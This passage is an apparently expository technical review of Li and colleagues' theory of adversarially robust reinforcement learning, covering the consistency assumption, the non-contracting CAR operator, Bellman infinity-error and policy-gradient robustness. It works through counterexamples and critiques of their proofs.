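Li and colleagues then compare Q* with the action-values of any other stationary policy under its strongest adversary. They write the difference as a discounted sum over the states that the other policy visits under attack. Each term is the gap, measured by Q*, between the best action and the one that policy takes. No term can be negative, so no other stationary policy does better.

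### Why the operator is not a contraction

Unlike the Bellman optimality operator, the CAR operator is not a contraction. As with pessimistic Q-learning, a tiny change in the estimates can change the agent's action and cause a large jump in the result.

Suppose a fruit-picking robot is either at a gate or in an orchard, and it can work or sell. Working at the gate earns nothing and takes the robot into the orchard. Working in the orchard earns 1, and the robot stays there. Selling at the gate earns 0.5 and ends the run. Selling in the orchard earns nothing, and the robot stays there. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and suppose the adversary can show the gate as the orchard or the orchard as the gate.

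Under Q*, working is worth 10 in the orchard and 9 at the gate, while selling is worth 9 in the orchard and 0.5 at the gate. Working is the only optimal action in both places, so the consistency assumption holds.

Take two estimates that both have the correct values for the orchard. For the gate, the first gives 1.1 for working and 1 for selling, and the second swaps these values, so the estimates differ by at most 0.1. With the first, the robot works whatever it observes, so the operator assigns 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 to working in the orchard. With the second, the adversary can show the gate to make the robot sell, so the operator assigns 1 + 0.9 · 9 = 9.1. The operator has increased the difference from 0.1 to 0.9. The consistency assumption doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to Q* and not to the intermediate estimates.

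Li and colleagues give a different example, on the interval from −1 to 1, but it fails as printed. Every action in it leads to the state −ε/2. From there, the adversary can show states at which both of the example's estimates favor the second action, so the operator gives the same result for both. Replacing −ε/2 with −3ε/4 fixes the example.

Without a contraction, there may also be more than one fixed point. The robot's problem has at least two:

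| Estimate | Work in orchard | Sell in orchard | Work at gate | Sell at gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Another fixed point | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the estimate in the second row, the robot sells whenever it observes the gate. The adversary can then make it sell in the orchard forever, so reaching the orchard is indeed worth nothing under attack. Working at the gate therefore looks useless, and the robot keeps selling there. Applying the operator again changes nothing, even though a robot that always worked would earn 10 in the orchard.

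So even when the consistency assumption holds, a fixed point of the CAR operator may not be Q*. The ordinary Bellman equation doesn't have this problem, because Q* is its only solution.

### What the convergence bound guarantees

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how far repeated application of the CAR operator can end up from Q*. The bound applies to smooth environments, in which similar states have similar rewards and transitions. If two states are a distance d apart, then for the same action their rewards may differ by at most L_r · d, and their next-state probabilities by at most L_P · d in total. The 2024 version also requires the consistency assumption.

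Start with an estimate Q₀ and apply the operator k times to get Qₖ. The largest error of Qₖ over all states and actions is then at most

γᵏ · ‖Q₀ − Q*‖ + γᵏ · D + 2γεL / (1 − γ).

The first term is the largest error in the initial estimate, which is multiplied by γ in each round, as in an ordinary MDP.

In the second term, D is twice the largest difference between an action's initial value at a state and at an allowed observation of that state. This term also shrinks, and it is zero if the initial estimate is the same everywhere.

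The third term does not shrink. Here ε is the size of the perturbations, and L = L_r + γ · C · L_P limits how fast the later estimates can change from one state to another. C is either the largest absolute value in Q₀ or the largest absolute reward divided by 1 − γ, whichever is larger.

The third term arises because the agent chooses its action based on the observed state instead of the true one. Suppose an estimate changes by at most v between a state and any allowed observation of it. By that estimate, the action that looks best at the observation is at most 2v worse at the true state than the best action there. Each round therefore multiplies the old error by γ and adds at most 2γv. After the first round, v is at most εL, and summing the contributions from all rounds gives the third term.

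This term can be very large. Suppose γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the initial values are zero everywhere. If the transitions don't depend on the state, the third term is 1.98. With L_P = 1 it is 198, although no value can exceed 100. For the orchard robot it is 342 if the gate and the orchard are a distance of 1 apart, so the bound is far too loose to rule out the second fixed point, which is at most 9 away from Q*.

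Li and colleagues describe the result as convergence to a suboptimal solution close to Q*, but the bound only limits how far from Q* the estimates can end up. The estimates could keep changing within that distance without converging.

### The exact condition for finite problems

The consistency assumption is sufficient for an agent to keep the full clean optimum under attack, but it isn't necessary. In a finite SA-MDP, some stationary policy has a worst-case value of V*(s) at every state if and only if the following condition holds:

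**For each observation, some action is optimal in every true state that can produce it.**

The condition is sufficient because the agent can respond to each observation with such an action, which is optimal in the true state whatever the adversary shows. The agent therefore earns V*(s) from every starting state s.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose a stationary policy keeps the clean optimum at every state. Take any observation o and any true state s that can produce it. The adversary can show o whenever the state is s. If the policy then had any chance of taking an action that isn't optimal in s, its value at s would be below V*(s), even if it acted perfectly afterwards. Since s was arbitrary, every action the policy might take on observing o must be optimal in every state that can produce o.

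The consistency assumption implies this condition, because under it all true states that can produce an observation have the same optimal actions as the observation, and any of these actions satisfies the condition. The converse is false for two reasons.

The first is ties between optimal actions. Suppose the adversary in the three-state example can confuse S2 with S3 but must report S1 truthfully, and suppose that moving from S2 to S3 now also earns 1. Both actions are then optimal in S2, but only A1 (staying) is optimal in S3. The sets of optimal actions differ, so the consistency assumption fails. But A1 is optimal in both states, so an agent that takes A1 on observing either keeps its value of 100. The agent has to break the tie correctly, though. A policy that takes A2 on observing S2 is also Bellman-optimal, but the adversary can show it S2 when the true state is S3, which reduces its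 value to about two thirds of the optimum.

The consistency assumption rules out such cases. Suppose that whenever the adversary can show s′ in place of s, it can also show s in place of s′, as it can when B(s) contains all points within ε of s. Then the assumption holds exactly when every Bellman-optimal policy still achieves the clean optimum under attack, however it breaks ties. The weaker condition requires only that at least one policy does.

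The second reason is that a false observation can still identify the true state. Suppose the adversary in the original three-state example always shows S2 for S1, S3 for S2 and S1 for S3. The consistency assumption fails because S1 and S2 have different optimal actions, but each observation still corresponds to only one true state. An agent that takes A2 on observing S2 and A1 otherwise earns 100 from every start, while the Bellman-optimal policy would get stuck in S1. If the adversary always has the option of reporting the true state, any policy that keeps the clean optimum must be Bellman-optimal.

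The original three-state example violates both conditions. The intrinsic neighborhood is {S1} for S1 and {S2, S3} for both S2 and S3, but every perturbation set contains all three states. Each observation can therefore come from any state, and no action is optimal in all three. As an ISA-MDP, the example becomes the harmless variant described earlier, in which the adversary can make the agent confuse only S2 and S3.

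An SA-MDP that fails the exact condition can still have an optimal robust policy, but its value must be below the clean optimum at some state. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, X and Y, whatever the agent does. The red button earns 1 in X and 0 in Y, while the green button earns 0.9 in X and 1 in Y. The adversary can show the agent either state at any time, and γ is 0.9. With true observations, the agent can earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10.

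As in the three-state example, we need to consider only stationary policies that ignore the observation. Pressing red with any positive probability gains up to 0.1 in X but loses up to 1 in Y, which lowers the value from both starting states. Always pressing green is therefore an optimal robust policy, with value 9.47 from X and 9.53 from Y. An agent that remembers its rewards can do better. After pressing green once, it can infer from the reward which state it was in, then follow the alternation and press the right button every time. This policy has value 9.9 from X and 10 from Y.

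The machine is also a counterexample to another part of Li and colleagues' theorem. They claim that if an optimal robust policy exists, its action-values under attack are a fixed point of the CAR operator, even without the consistency assumption. In X, pressing red once and then always green is worth 9.57, slightly more than the 9.47 for always pressing green. The CAR operator assumes that the agent takes the action with the highest value in the state it observes, so an agent that observes X would press red. The adversary could then make it press red in Y by showing it X, so the operator lowers the value of red in X from 9.57 to 8.67. The optimal robust policy avoids this loss by pressing green even when it observes X, so its action-values are not a fixed point. The existence theorem doesn't depend on this claim.

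## How much the consistency assumption excludes

Li and colleagues argue that few states violate the consistency assumption in complex tasks. They support this with a theorem about where violations can occur and examples from Atari games.

### The argument that violations are rare

A state s violates the assumption if its perturbation set B(s) contains an observation with a different set of optimal actions. In 2024, Li and colleagues proved that when B(s) consists of all points within ε of s, every violating state lies within ε of a point where actions tie for optimal or where Q* jumps and the optimal action changes.

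Suppose the adversary can show s′ in place of s, and the two states have different optimal actions. If two actions tie for optimal anywhere on the straight line from s to s′, the tie lies within ε of s. If there is no tie, every point on the line has a single optimal action, and that action must change somewhere along the line. Where Q* is continuous, an action that is strictly best at one point is also strictly best at all nearby points, so the change can only happen where Q* is discontinuous.

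The line has to stay inside the state space, but the published theorem doesn't state this condition. In the three-state example, no state has a tie, and Q* is continuous because the states are isolated points. The theorem would therefore imply that no state violates the assumption, but all three do. However, Li and colleagues limit their theory to continuous state spaces, and the theorem is correct if the space has no gaps.

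Li and colleagues then estimate how much of the state space violates the assumption. If Q* is continuous and there are finitely many ties, the violating states fit inside balls of radius ε, one around each tie. In d dimensions, the volume of each ball is proportional to εᵈ, which is on the order of 10⁻²⁰ for ε = 0.01 and d = 10. They prove this only for finitely many ties, but they give εᵈ as the approximate size for complex tasks in general. In the 2025 paper, they call the set of ties "nearly empty" in most complex environments and the difference between an ISA-MDP and an SA-MDP "negligible".

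The experimental evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who used two standard attacks on frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues used in 2017, shifts every pixel once by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the result within ε of the original. Li and colleagues show frames before and after an attack, with arrows marking the movement of the ball or the cars. The altered frames still show the same situation, so the best move should be the same. However, these are selected examples, and Li and colleagues don't count how often the optimal action changes. Counting would require Q*, which is unknown for these games.

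### Boundaries between regions

If a continuous state space is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, the assumption can hold at every state only if the task is trivial. Any two states are joined by a chain of states in which each is within ε of the next. Under the assumption, neighbors in the chain have the same set of optimal actions. The same actions are therefore optimal everywhere, and the agent could ignore its observations without losing anything.

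The claim that ties are nearly absent has a similar problem. If Q* is continuous, the optimal action can change only at a tie, so a task with a connected state space and no ties has one action that is optimal everywhere. In two or more dimensions, the same holds with finitely many ties, because a path between two other states can go around them. So if Q* is continuous and the state space is connected, the case in which Li and colleagues prove the εᵈ estimate contains, except in one dimension, only tasks that an agent could solve without observing the state.

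In other tasks, ties form the boundaries between regions with different optimal actions. Two actions tie where Q*(s, a₁) = Q*(s, a₂), which is one equation in d coordinates, so the ties normally form a set of dimension d − 1, such as a curve in the plane. The volume of states within ε of such a boundary is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.01 and a straight boundary crosses a unit square parallel to one side, these states make up 2% of the area, whereas the states within ε of a single isolated tie would make up 0.03%. The share is also 2% for a flat boundary that crosses a ten-dimensional unit cube parallel to a face.

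For example, suppose a car has to reach a depot at the center of a city of 101 × 101 blocks, and the adversary can report the true block or one of the four next to it. Driving south and driving west are equally good northeast of the depot, but only driving south is optimal due north of it. The set of optimal actions changes along the two streets that cross at the depot, and the assumption fails at 597 of the 10,201 blocks, or 5.9%.

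Most of these violations are harmless because they involve ties that the car can break safely. On a block next to the north–south street, it can drive toward the depot's row, which is also the right choice on the street itself. By the exact condition for keeping the clean optimum, an observation causes a conflict only if no single action is optimal in all the true states that could produce it. Only the depot and the four blocks diagonally next to it are such observations. The conflicts here are confined to the area around one point, as Li and colleagues suggest, but only because two directions tie across large areas of the city.

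Continuous actions make the assumption much more restrictive. Li and colleagues assumed finitely many actions in their theory, but in 2025 they also applied the ISA-MDP to simulated robots whose motors can exert any force within a range. If the best force on a joint changes gradually with the joint's angle, almost every false reading changes the optimal action. The intrinsic neighborhood of s then contains little besides s, so an adversary confined to it can hardly do anything. The existence theorem would still hold, but it would cover almost no attacks.

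### Images that no game produces

The assumption is more plausible for video games, because the pixel values of different real frames are far apart. When the ball in Pong moves, some pixels change from the background color to the ball's color. That change is far larger than 1/255, which is the smallest step in an 8-bit image and a typical size of attack.

If real frames are more than ε apart and the adversary can only show real frames, it has to show the true one, so the SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP. FGSM and PGD instead produce images that the game can never display. Q* is undefined for these images because the game has no rewards or transitions that start from them. We therefore can't ask whether an altered image has the same optimal actions as the original until we define Q* for altered images.

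One natural choice is to give an altered image the action-values of the frame it came from. This is unambiguous as long as no image could have come from two frames with different optimal actions, which is certain if such frames are more than 2ε apart. The assumption then holds by definition, so testing whether attacks change the optimal action adds no information. The existence result still has content, because a policy that looks up the nearest real frame and plays the best action for it loses no reward under attack. If a network fails in such a game, the cause is the network rather than a conflict in the task.

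Alternatively, we could treat every possible image as a state. The space is then connected, because any frame can fade into any other in 255 steps of 1/255. If "up" is best in the first frame and "down" in the last, the optimal action has to change along the way. That change matters only if the game can show images near it, so we should require the assumption only at states the agent can reach. A robot's reachable joint angles and speeds usually have no gaps, so this weaker requirement helps less with robots than with games.

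Volume is also a poor measure of how common violations are among images. Among all 84 × 84 grayscale images with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, nearly all have an average brightness within 0.01 of one half. An adversary that changes each pixel by up to 1/255 can shift this average by 0.004. If the optimal action depends on whether the average is above one half, that shift is enough to change the optimal action for about three quarters of the images. High dimension makes the violating region larger in this example. But almost all of these images are random static, so the three-quarters figure is not evidence about any actual game.

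### A bound that needs only smoothness

A better defense of Li and colleagues' conclusion is that mistakes near a boundary may be cheap, because the two actions are almost equally good there. This argument doesn't need the consistency assumption. Suppose that, for each action, Q* changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The Bellman-optimal policy then loses at most

2Lε / (1 − γ)

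from any starting state, whatever the adversary does.

For the proof, let s be the true state and ŝ the observation. Let a be the action that the policy takes, which has the highest Q* at ŝ, and let b be the best action at s. Then

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(ŝ, a) − Lε ≥ Q*(ŝ, b) − Lε ≥ Q*(s, b) − 2Lε.

The first and last steps use smoothness, and the middle one uses the fact that a is best at ŝ. An agent given a false observation therefore chooses an action at most 2Lε worse than the best one. The loss from s is this shortfall plus γ times the expected loss from the next state. Summing the discounted shortfalls over all time steps gives the bound.

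No policy can have a worst-case value above V*(s), so the Bellman-optimal policy is also within 2Lε/(1 − γ) of the best possible worst-case value at every state. When this bound is small, the policy is nearly an optimal robust policy for the full SA-MDP, including the observations that an ISA-MDP excludes. The proof also works for continuous actions if each state has a best action.

Suppose a buyer sees one item at each step, with a random value s between −1 and 1. Buying it earns s and passing earns 0. The adversary can misstate the value by up to ε = 0.01, and γ is 0.99. L is 1, so the bound on the loss is 2. With true observations, the buyer takes every item of positive value and earns 25 on average. The adversary can cause a mistake only if the value is within 0.01 of zero. That applies to 1% of items, and each mistake loses 0.005 on average, so the total loss averages only 0.005. Halving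 ε would halve both the frequency of these violations and their average loss, so the total loss would fall to a quarter.

Smoothness does not always ensure that the assumption holds. For another proof, Li and colleagues use a process in which the agent moves left or right along a line from −1 to 1. At position s, moving right earns an amount proportional to s, and moving left earns the negative of that amount. If the rewards are s and −s, each step is 0.01, and ε and γ are the same as for the buyer, the agent should move away from zero and then stay at the end of the line. Only positions within 0.01 of zero, which make up 1% of the line, violate the assumption.

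An agent that starts at 0.005 earns 63.1 with true observations. The adversary can make it step to −0.005 by reporting a position just left of zero, then make it step back by reporting one just right of zero. Repeating this keeps the agent near zero, and its total is −0.5. Each mistake returns the agent to a place where the adversary can fool it again, whereas the buyer's mistakes don't affect which item comes next. The bound permits this loss because L is about 64, which makes the bound 128, more than any policy can earn. An agent that starts more than 0.01 from zero loses nothing.

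Whether the bound is useful depends on L. A lemma by Li and colleagues implies that Q* satisfies the smoothness condition with

L = L_r + γ · L_P · max|r| / (1 − γ),

where L_r and L_P limit how fast rewards and transitions change, as in the convergence bound for the CAR operator. With the numbers used there, the result is almost the same: the loss is at most 2 if the transitions don't depend on the state, but the bound is a useless 200 if L_P is 1.

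The lemma never applies when movement is deterministic and depends continuously on the state, as on the line above. Two different next states have no probability in common, however close together they are, so no finite L_P works. A different condition covers some of these cases. If taking the same action in two states never multiplies the distance between them by more than K, and γK is less than 1, then L is at most L_r/(1 − γK). For the line, K is 1 and the bound is 100. If small differences grow quickly, as when a robot is about to fall over, γK can exceed 1, and then this argument gives no bound.

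### When one mistake is fatal

Jumps in Q* are more dangerous than ties, because at a jump the wrong action can be far worse than the right one even though the states on either side are almost the same.

Suppose a robot patrols a ledge of 100 cells that ends at a cliff. Moving forward earns 1 and takes the robot to the next cell. Turning back earns nothing and returns it to cell 1. If it moves forward from cell 100, it falls and never earns anything again. Let γ be 0.999, and let the adversary report the true cell or an adjacent one. The Bellman-optimal policy is to move forward on cells 1 to 99 and turn back on cell 100.

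Only cells 99 and 100 violate the assumption. The strongest adversary reports the true cell until the robot reaches cell 100 and then reports cell 99. The robot walks off the cliff, so a single false observation reduces its value by 90%. A more cautious robot also turns back when it observes cell 99. The table gives both policies' values from cell 1.

| Policy | True observations | Strongest attack |
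|---|---|---|
| Turn back on observing cell 100 | 990.5 | 94.3 |
| Turn back on observing cell 99 or 100 | 990.4 | 990.3 |

An ISA-MDP would require the adversary to report cell 100 truthfully, and the existence theorem would then guarantee the first robot its full 990.5. Violating states make up only 2% of the ledge, but the robot passes through them on every patrol, and the entire loss comes from one of them. The size of the loss therefore depends on how often the agent visits these states and how much it loses from a mistake there, not on the fraction of states that are violating.

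The cautious robot also shows that excluding these states can mislead training. Its policy is almost perfect in the full SA-MDP, but it isn't Bellman-optimal. A method that learned Q* exactly and always took the highest-valued action would produce the robot that falls.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation on a narrow bridge. In open areas, where nearby states have similar futures, an attacker could remove nearly all the information in the agent's observations and the agent could still recover. The same attack on the bridge would make crossing almost impossible. A robust agent should learn to avoid the bridge if there is another route, but if there isn't, full-strength attacks during training would leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

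### Perturbation sets that depend on the state

Later work from the same group keeps the assumption. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* confines the adversary to intrinsic neighborhoods in its formal problem and states that robustness and optimality are in principle aligned "in most practical tasks". It cites the 2024 and 2025 papers for this but doesn't count violations of the assumption itself. Its experiments use simulated robots and standard attacks with a fixed ε. Confining these attacks to intrinsic neighborhoods would require knowing Q*, so the experiments don't test the problem the theory describes. Other researchers, including Pedley and colleagues in their bounds on the loss, still allow every observation within ε.

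Two papers from 2026 replace the uniform ball with sets that depend on how much harm an attack can do. Schott and colleagues limit attacks during training so that some of the reward always remains achievable. For each state and action, they compare the best value without an attack to the best value under the worst attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent adapted to it can still recover at least a fraction α of the difference. Every attack meets this condition when α = 0, while α = 1 requires that the full clean optimum remain achievable, as it does in an ISA-MDP.

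Intermediate values of α allow some harm, which gives the agent a reason to prefer safer routes. Apart from an error term, the agent switches to a safer action if its gain under the worst attack exceeds α/(1 − α) times its loss without an attack. For α = 0.3, it would give up 1 unit of clean value for a gain of more than 0.43. On a small grid with attacks on the agent's movement, ordinary robust planning made the agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while the version with α = 0.3 reached it. This condition is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because it concerns an agent that has adapted to one particular attack, and a fixed policy may still do badly against another.

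An evaluator can estimate the limits that Chen and colleagues derive from a user's accepted loss by using the policy's own behavior, without the Q* that intrinsic neighborhoods require. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, an ordinary agent had a discounted return of 421.5 without an attack. The most harmful of four attacks reduced this return by 84.8 with a uniform ε of 0.05, and by 399.2 with a uniform ε of 0.20. When Chen and colleagues set the accepted loss to 20, the largest loss under their limits was 17.2. The largest measured loss stayed within the accepted amount in 37 of 48 combinations of task, training method and accepted loss.

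The same uniform ε of 0.20 reduced the reward of an agent trained for robustness by only 11.6 on HalfCheetah. The danger of a perturbation therefore depends on the policy as well as the task, whereas an intrinsic neighborhood depends only on the task and the perturbation set.

Limits of this kind are useful for finding where a policy is fragile, but they don't constrain a real attacker or a broken sensor. Chen and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Sun and others, who use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to produce realistic observations that differ in meaning from the original image. Such an attack can show the agent a plausible scene that calls for a different action, which the consistency assumption rules out.

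## Why a small average error leaves a policy open to attack: the Bellman infinity-error

Under the consistency assumption, an agent that acts on Q* loses nothing to an attack. Agents trained with ordinary Q-learning aren't robust, even though the method is meant to learn Q*. In the Atari game RoadRunner, a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q*, scored 41,492 on average. It scored 0 when Li and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 1/255 to mislead it.

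They explain that training never reaches Q* exactly, and that standard training keeps only the average error small. An adversary can search the observations near the true state for one where the error is large, and show the agent that observation.

### Average and largest errors

Let Q be the trained estimate. For a finite number p of at least 1, its L^p distance from Q* is

‖Q − Q*‖ₚ = ( ∫ Σ |Q(s, a) − Q*(s, a)|ᵖ ds )^(1/p).

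The integral runs over states and the sum over actions. If the state space has volume 1, the L^1 distance is the average error over states, summed over actions. A higher p gives large errors more weight. The L^∞ distance, ‖Q − Q*‖∞, is the largest error at any state and action, no matter how small the region where it occurs.

The greedy policy takes the action g(s) with the highest Q at the state it observes. Li and colleagues compare two sets of states. A state s is misjudged if g(s) is not optimal there:

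Q*(s, g(s)) < max Q*(s, a).

It is exploitable if the adversary can show some ŝ in B(s) that leads to an action that is not optimal in s:

Q*(s, g(ŝ)) < max Q*(s, a).

With true observations, the agent makes mistakes only in misjudged states. Under attack, it can make them in every exploitable state.

### Ten narrow spikes

Suppose a machine receives one parcel at each step, with a random weight s between 0 and 1. Packing a parcel of any weight earns 0.5, and rejecting it earns nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the adversary can misreport the weight by up to ε = 0.05. Packing is the only optimal action at every weight, so the consistency assumption holds. Q* is 5 for packing and 4.5 for rejecting.

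Suppose the machine's estimate equals Q* except in ten spikes, centered at weights 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Each spike is 0.0001 wide, and inside it the estimated value of packing is 4 instead of 5. The average error is 10 · 0.0001 · 1 = 0.001.

With true observations, the machine wrongly rejects one parcel in a thousand and earns 4.995 instead of 5. But every weight is within 0.05 of a spike, so the adversary can always report a weight inside one. The machine then rejects every parcel and earns nothing. A machine that acted on the exact Q* would still earn 5 under the same attack.

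The table gives the distance of this estimate from Q*, and the distance if each spike were only 0.00000001 wide.

| Distance | Spikes 0.0001 wide | Spikes 0.00000001 wide |
|---|---|---|
| L^1 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| L^2 | 0.032 | 0.0003 |
| L^10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| L^∞ | 1 | 1 |

Narrowing the spikes reduces the L^p distance for every finite p but leaves the L^∞ distance at 1, and the narrower spikes are just as useful to the adversary.

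### The theorem about distance from Q*

Li and colleagues prove a general version for the line from −1 to 1 described earlier, where moving right earns ks, moving left earns −ks, and the agent should move away from zero. For any finite p and any δ above 0, there is an estimate within an L^p distance of δ from Q* that is wrong only on a set of states of size O(δ) but is exploitable at almost every state.

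The proof places n spikes of width δᵖ/n² on each unit of length. In each spike, the value of the better action is too low by n^(1/p). Raising this height to the power p gives n, so the spikes contribute n · (δᵖ/n²) · n = δᵖ to the integral, and the distance for that action is δ. If n is greater than 1/ε, the adversary can reach a spike from every state. If n^(1/p) is also greater than 1/(1 − γ), every spike is high enough to reverse the agent's choice.

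For p = 2, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the proof needs more than 10,000 of these spikes per unit of length, each about 100 high and 10⁻¹⁴ wide. Neighboring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 · 10⁻⁸ apart, so an ordinary network with 32-bit inputs could not receive most positions inside the spikes. Much milder spikes can do the same damage, as the parcel machine shows.

The theorem's other half concerns estimates that are within δ of Q* everywhere. On this line, the better action at s leads the other by more than 2k|s|. An error of δ can raise one action and lower the other, closing a gap of at most 2δ, so the agent misjudges only positions within δ/k of zero. The adversary can exploit positions up to ε further out. The exploitable set therefore has length at most

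2ε + 2δ/k,

which Li and colleagues write as 2ε + O(δ). With k = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, that is 0.03, or 1.5% of the line.

The 2ε remains even if the estimate is perfect, because the line violates the consistency assumption near zero. A small exploitable set also doesn't guarantee a small loss, as the example of the agent trapped near zero showed.

This half of the theorem has a technical gap because Li and colleagues use the standard L^∞ distance, which ignores errors on sets of zero length. Suppose an estimate equals Q* except at rational numbers, where it prefers the wrong action. Its L^∞ distance from Q* is 0, but every state has a rational number within ε of it, so the adversary can exploit almost every state. The result needs the true maximum error. For a continuous estimate, the L^∞ distance equals that maximum here, because Q* is continuous on this line. The usual neural networks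 are continuous.

### From Bellman error to distance

Training can't minimize the distance from Q* directly, because Q* is unknown. Q-learning works with the Bellman error instead, which is the amount by which Q fails the Bellman optimality equation:

| r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |.

If the Bellman error is zero everywhere, Q equals Q*. In practice the error is only small, so we need to know when a small error guarantees that Q is close to Q*. Li and colleagues borrow a notion of stability from research on neural networks that solve differential equations. The Bellman equation is (L^q, L^p)-stable if there is a constant C such that, whenever the L^q norm of the Bellman error is small enough, the L^p distance between Q and Q* is at most C times that norm.

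The Bellman infinity-error is the largest Bellman error over all states and actions. It controls the L^∞ distance in every MDP. Let e be the Bellman infinity-error and D the largest distance between Q and Q*. Substituting Q into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation changes it by at most e and produces a function within γD of Q*, by the contraction property. So D is at most e + γD, which gives

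D ≤ e / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, the distance is at most 100 times the Bellman infinity-error.

This also gives a sufficient condition for robustness. If the best action's Q* value exceeds every other action's by more than 2e/(1 − γ) at every state, the greedy policy is Bellman-optimal, and under the consistency assumption it is an optimal robust policy. For the parcel machine, the gap is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, so any e below 0.025 is enough.

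The estimate with ten spikes fails this test badly because its Bellman infinity-error is almost 1. Its average Bellman error, summed over both actions, is only 0.0019, so someone who monitored only the average during training would see almost nothing wrong with an estimate that loses everything under attack.

### Conditions on p and q

For finite p, stability also depends on how concentrated the transitions are. Let C_P be the largest L^(p/(p−1)) norm of the next-state density over all states and actions. Let |A| be the number of actions and μ(S) the volume of the state space. Li and colleagues prove that the Bellman equation is (L^q, L^p)-stable under three conditions:

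- γ · C_P < 1
- p ≥ 1 and p > log(|A| · μ(S)) / log(1/(γ · C_P))
- q ≥ p

They allow equality in the second bound, but the denominator of their constant, 1 − γ · C_P · (|A| · μ(S))^(1/p), is zero when equality holds.

These conditions require a large p. For the parcel machine, the next weight is uniform over the whole space, so C_P is 1 and p must exceed 6.6. If γ were 0.99, p would have to exceed 69. With γ still at 0.99 and the next state uniform over only 1% of the space, p would have to exceed 527. Deterministic movement in a continuous space has no density, so the result doesn't apply for any finite p. The case p = ∞ always works, because C_P is then 1, but the last condition then requires q = ∞ as well.

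For the converse result, Li and colleagues give an MDP that is not (L^q, L^p)-stable for any q and p with 1 ≤ q < p ≤ ∞. The agent moves along the line from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and its reward rises with its position. Moving right is best at positions above zero. The proof adds a bump of height h and width w to the value of moving right at positions just above zero.

This bump causes Bellman errors in only three short stretches: at the bump, and one step away on either side, where an action leads into it. The L^q norm of the Bellman error is therefore at most 3h · w^(1/q), while the L^p distance from Q* is at least h · (w/2)^(1/p). If q is less than p, the ratio of this distance to the Bellman error grows without limit as the bump narrows. With q = 1, p = ∞ and w = 0.0001, the L^1 Bellman error is at most 0.0003h, but the largest error in Q is h.

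Controlling the L^∞ distance in every MDP thus requires the Bellman infinity-error. However, the bump in this proof raises the value of an action that was already the best, so it leaves the greedy policy unchanged and does no harm under attack. The proof shows that a small average Bellman error doesn't control the distance from Q*, but it doesn't show that the policy can be fragile. The parcel machine is an example of that fragility, because its spikes do change the agent's actions.

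### Weighting by visits

A DQN doesn't learn from all states equally. It collects data by acting, so its loss is an average over the states and actions that it visits. Let d(s, a) be the density of these visits, with later visits discounted. Li and colleagues multiply the Bellman error f by this density before measuring its size:

‖f‖ₚ,d = ( ∫ Σ |d(s, a) · f(s, a)|ᵖ ds )^(1/p).

For p = 1, this is the ordinary DQN loss with absolute errors. For p = ∞, it is the largest product of visit density and error. The measure is a seminorm rather than a norm. Errors in places the agent never visits don't count, so it can be zero even if f is not.

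If the visit density is at least c everywhere, the L^∞ distance from Q* is at most the weighted infinity-error divided by c(1 − γ). With c = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 100,000 times the weighted error, so a small weighted error still allows a large error in a rarely visited region. The instability result also holds for the weighted error, in that for q less than p, some MDP is unstable under every policy whose visit density is bounded.

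In 2024, Li and colleagues stated the positive result for "practical" DQN training. In their 2025 version of the theorem, they explicitly require a fixed policy and a density bounded below by some c > 0. They argue that exploration ensures this bound, since the agent sometimes takes random actions. But random actions only ensure that the agent tries every action in the states it reaches, and it may not reach every state.

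Suppose an agent starts at zero on the line and moves in steps of exactly 0.1. It can visit only 21 positions, however much it explores. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues prove that the Bellman equation is unstable in this case for every p and q, including q = ∞. At every other position, the estimate can be wrong by any amount without changing the measured Bellman error, and the adversary can report those positions.

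The same problem affects agents that play video games, because the agent never visits attacked images. Even minimizing the largest error on visited frames would not protect the agent. Training must also test the estimate on perturbed observations, as Li and colleagues do in their method, CAR-DQN.

### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's action probabilities directly, without having to learn Q*. In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the argument to two of these methods, REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO). They treat each update as moving the current policy π toward an improved policy φ. For REINFORCE, φ multiplies each action's probability by its action-value and rescales the results to sum to 1, which requires positive action-values. For PPO, φ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage and β is a positive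 constant.

Both methods reduce a weighted average, over visited states, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between φ and π. This is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it is zero only if they are the same. The infinity measurement error replaces the average with a maximum:

max over s of μ(s) · KL(φ(· | s), π(· | s)),

where μ(s) is the weight of state s. PPO uses the KL divergence with φ and π exchanged.

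Suppose that, in the parcel machine example, φ packs with probability 0.9 at every weight, and π does the same except in the ten narrow intervals, where it packs with probability 0.1. The KL divergence is 1.76 inside the intervals and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.0018. Yet an adversary can make a machine using π reject 90% of parcels instead of 10%. Li and colleagues prove that such policies exist when any finite power k replaces the average, and for every way of weighting the states.

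A small infinity measurement error prevents this wherever φ has a clear preference. If the error is δ, Pinsker's inequality implies that no action's probability at s differs between φ and π by more than √(δ / 2μ(s)). Suppose φ gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and δ is 0.001. At a state with weight 1, the probabilities can change by at most about 0.022, so the preferred action stays the same. At a state with weight 0.01, the limit is about 0.22, which is large enough for the preference to reverse.

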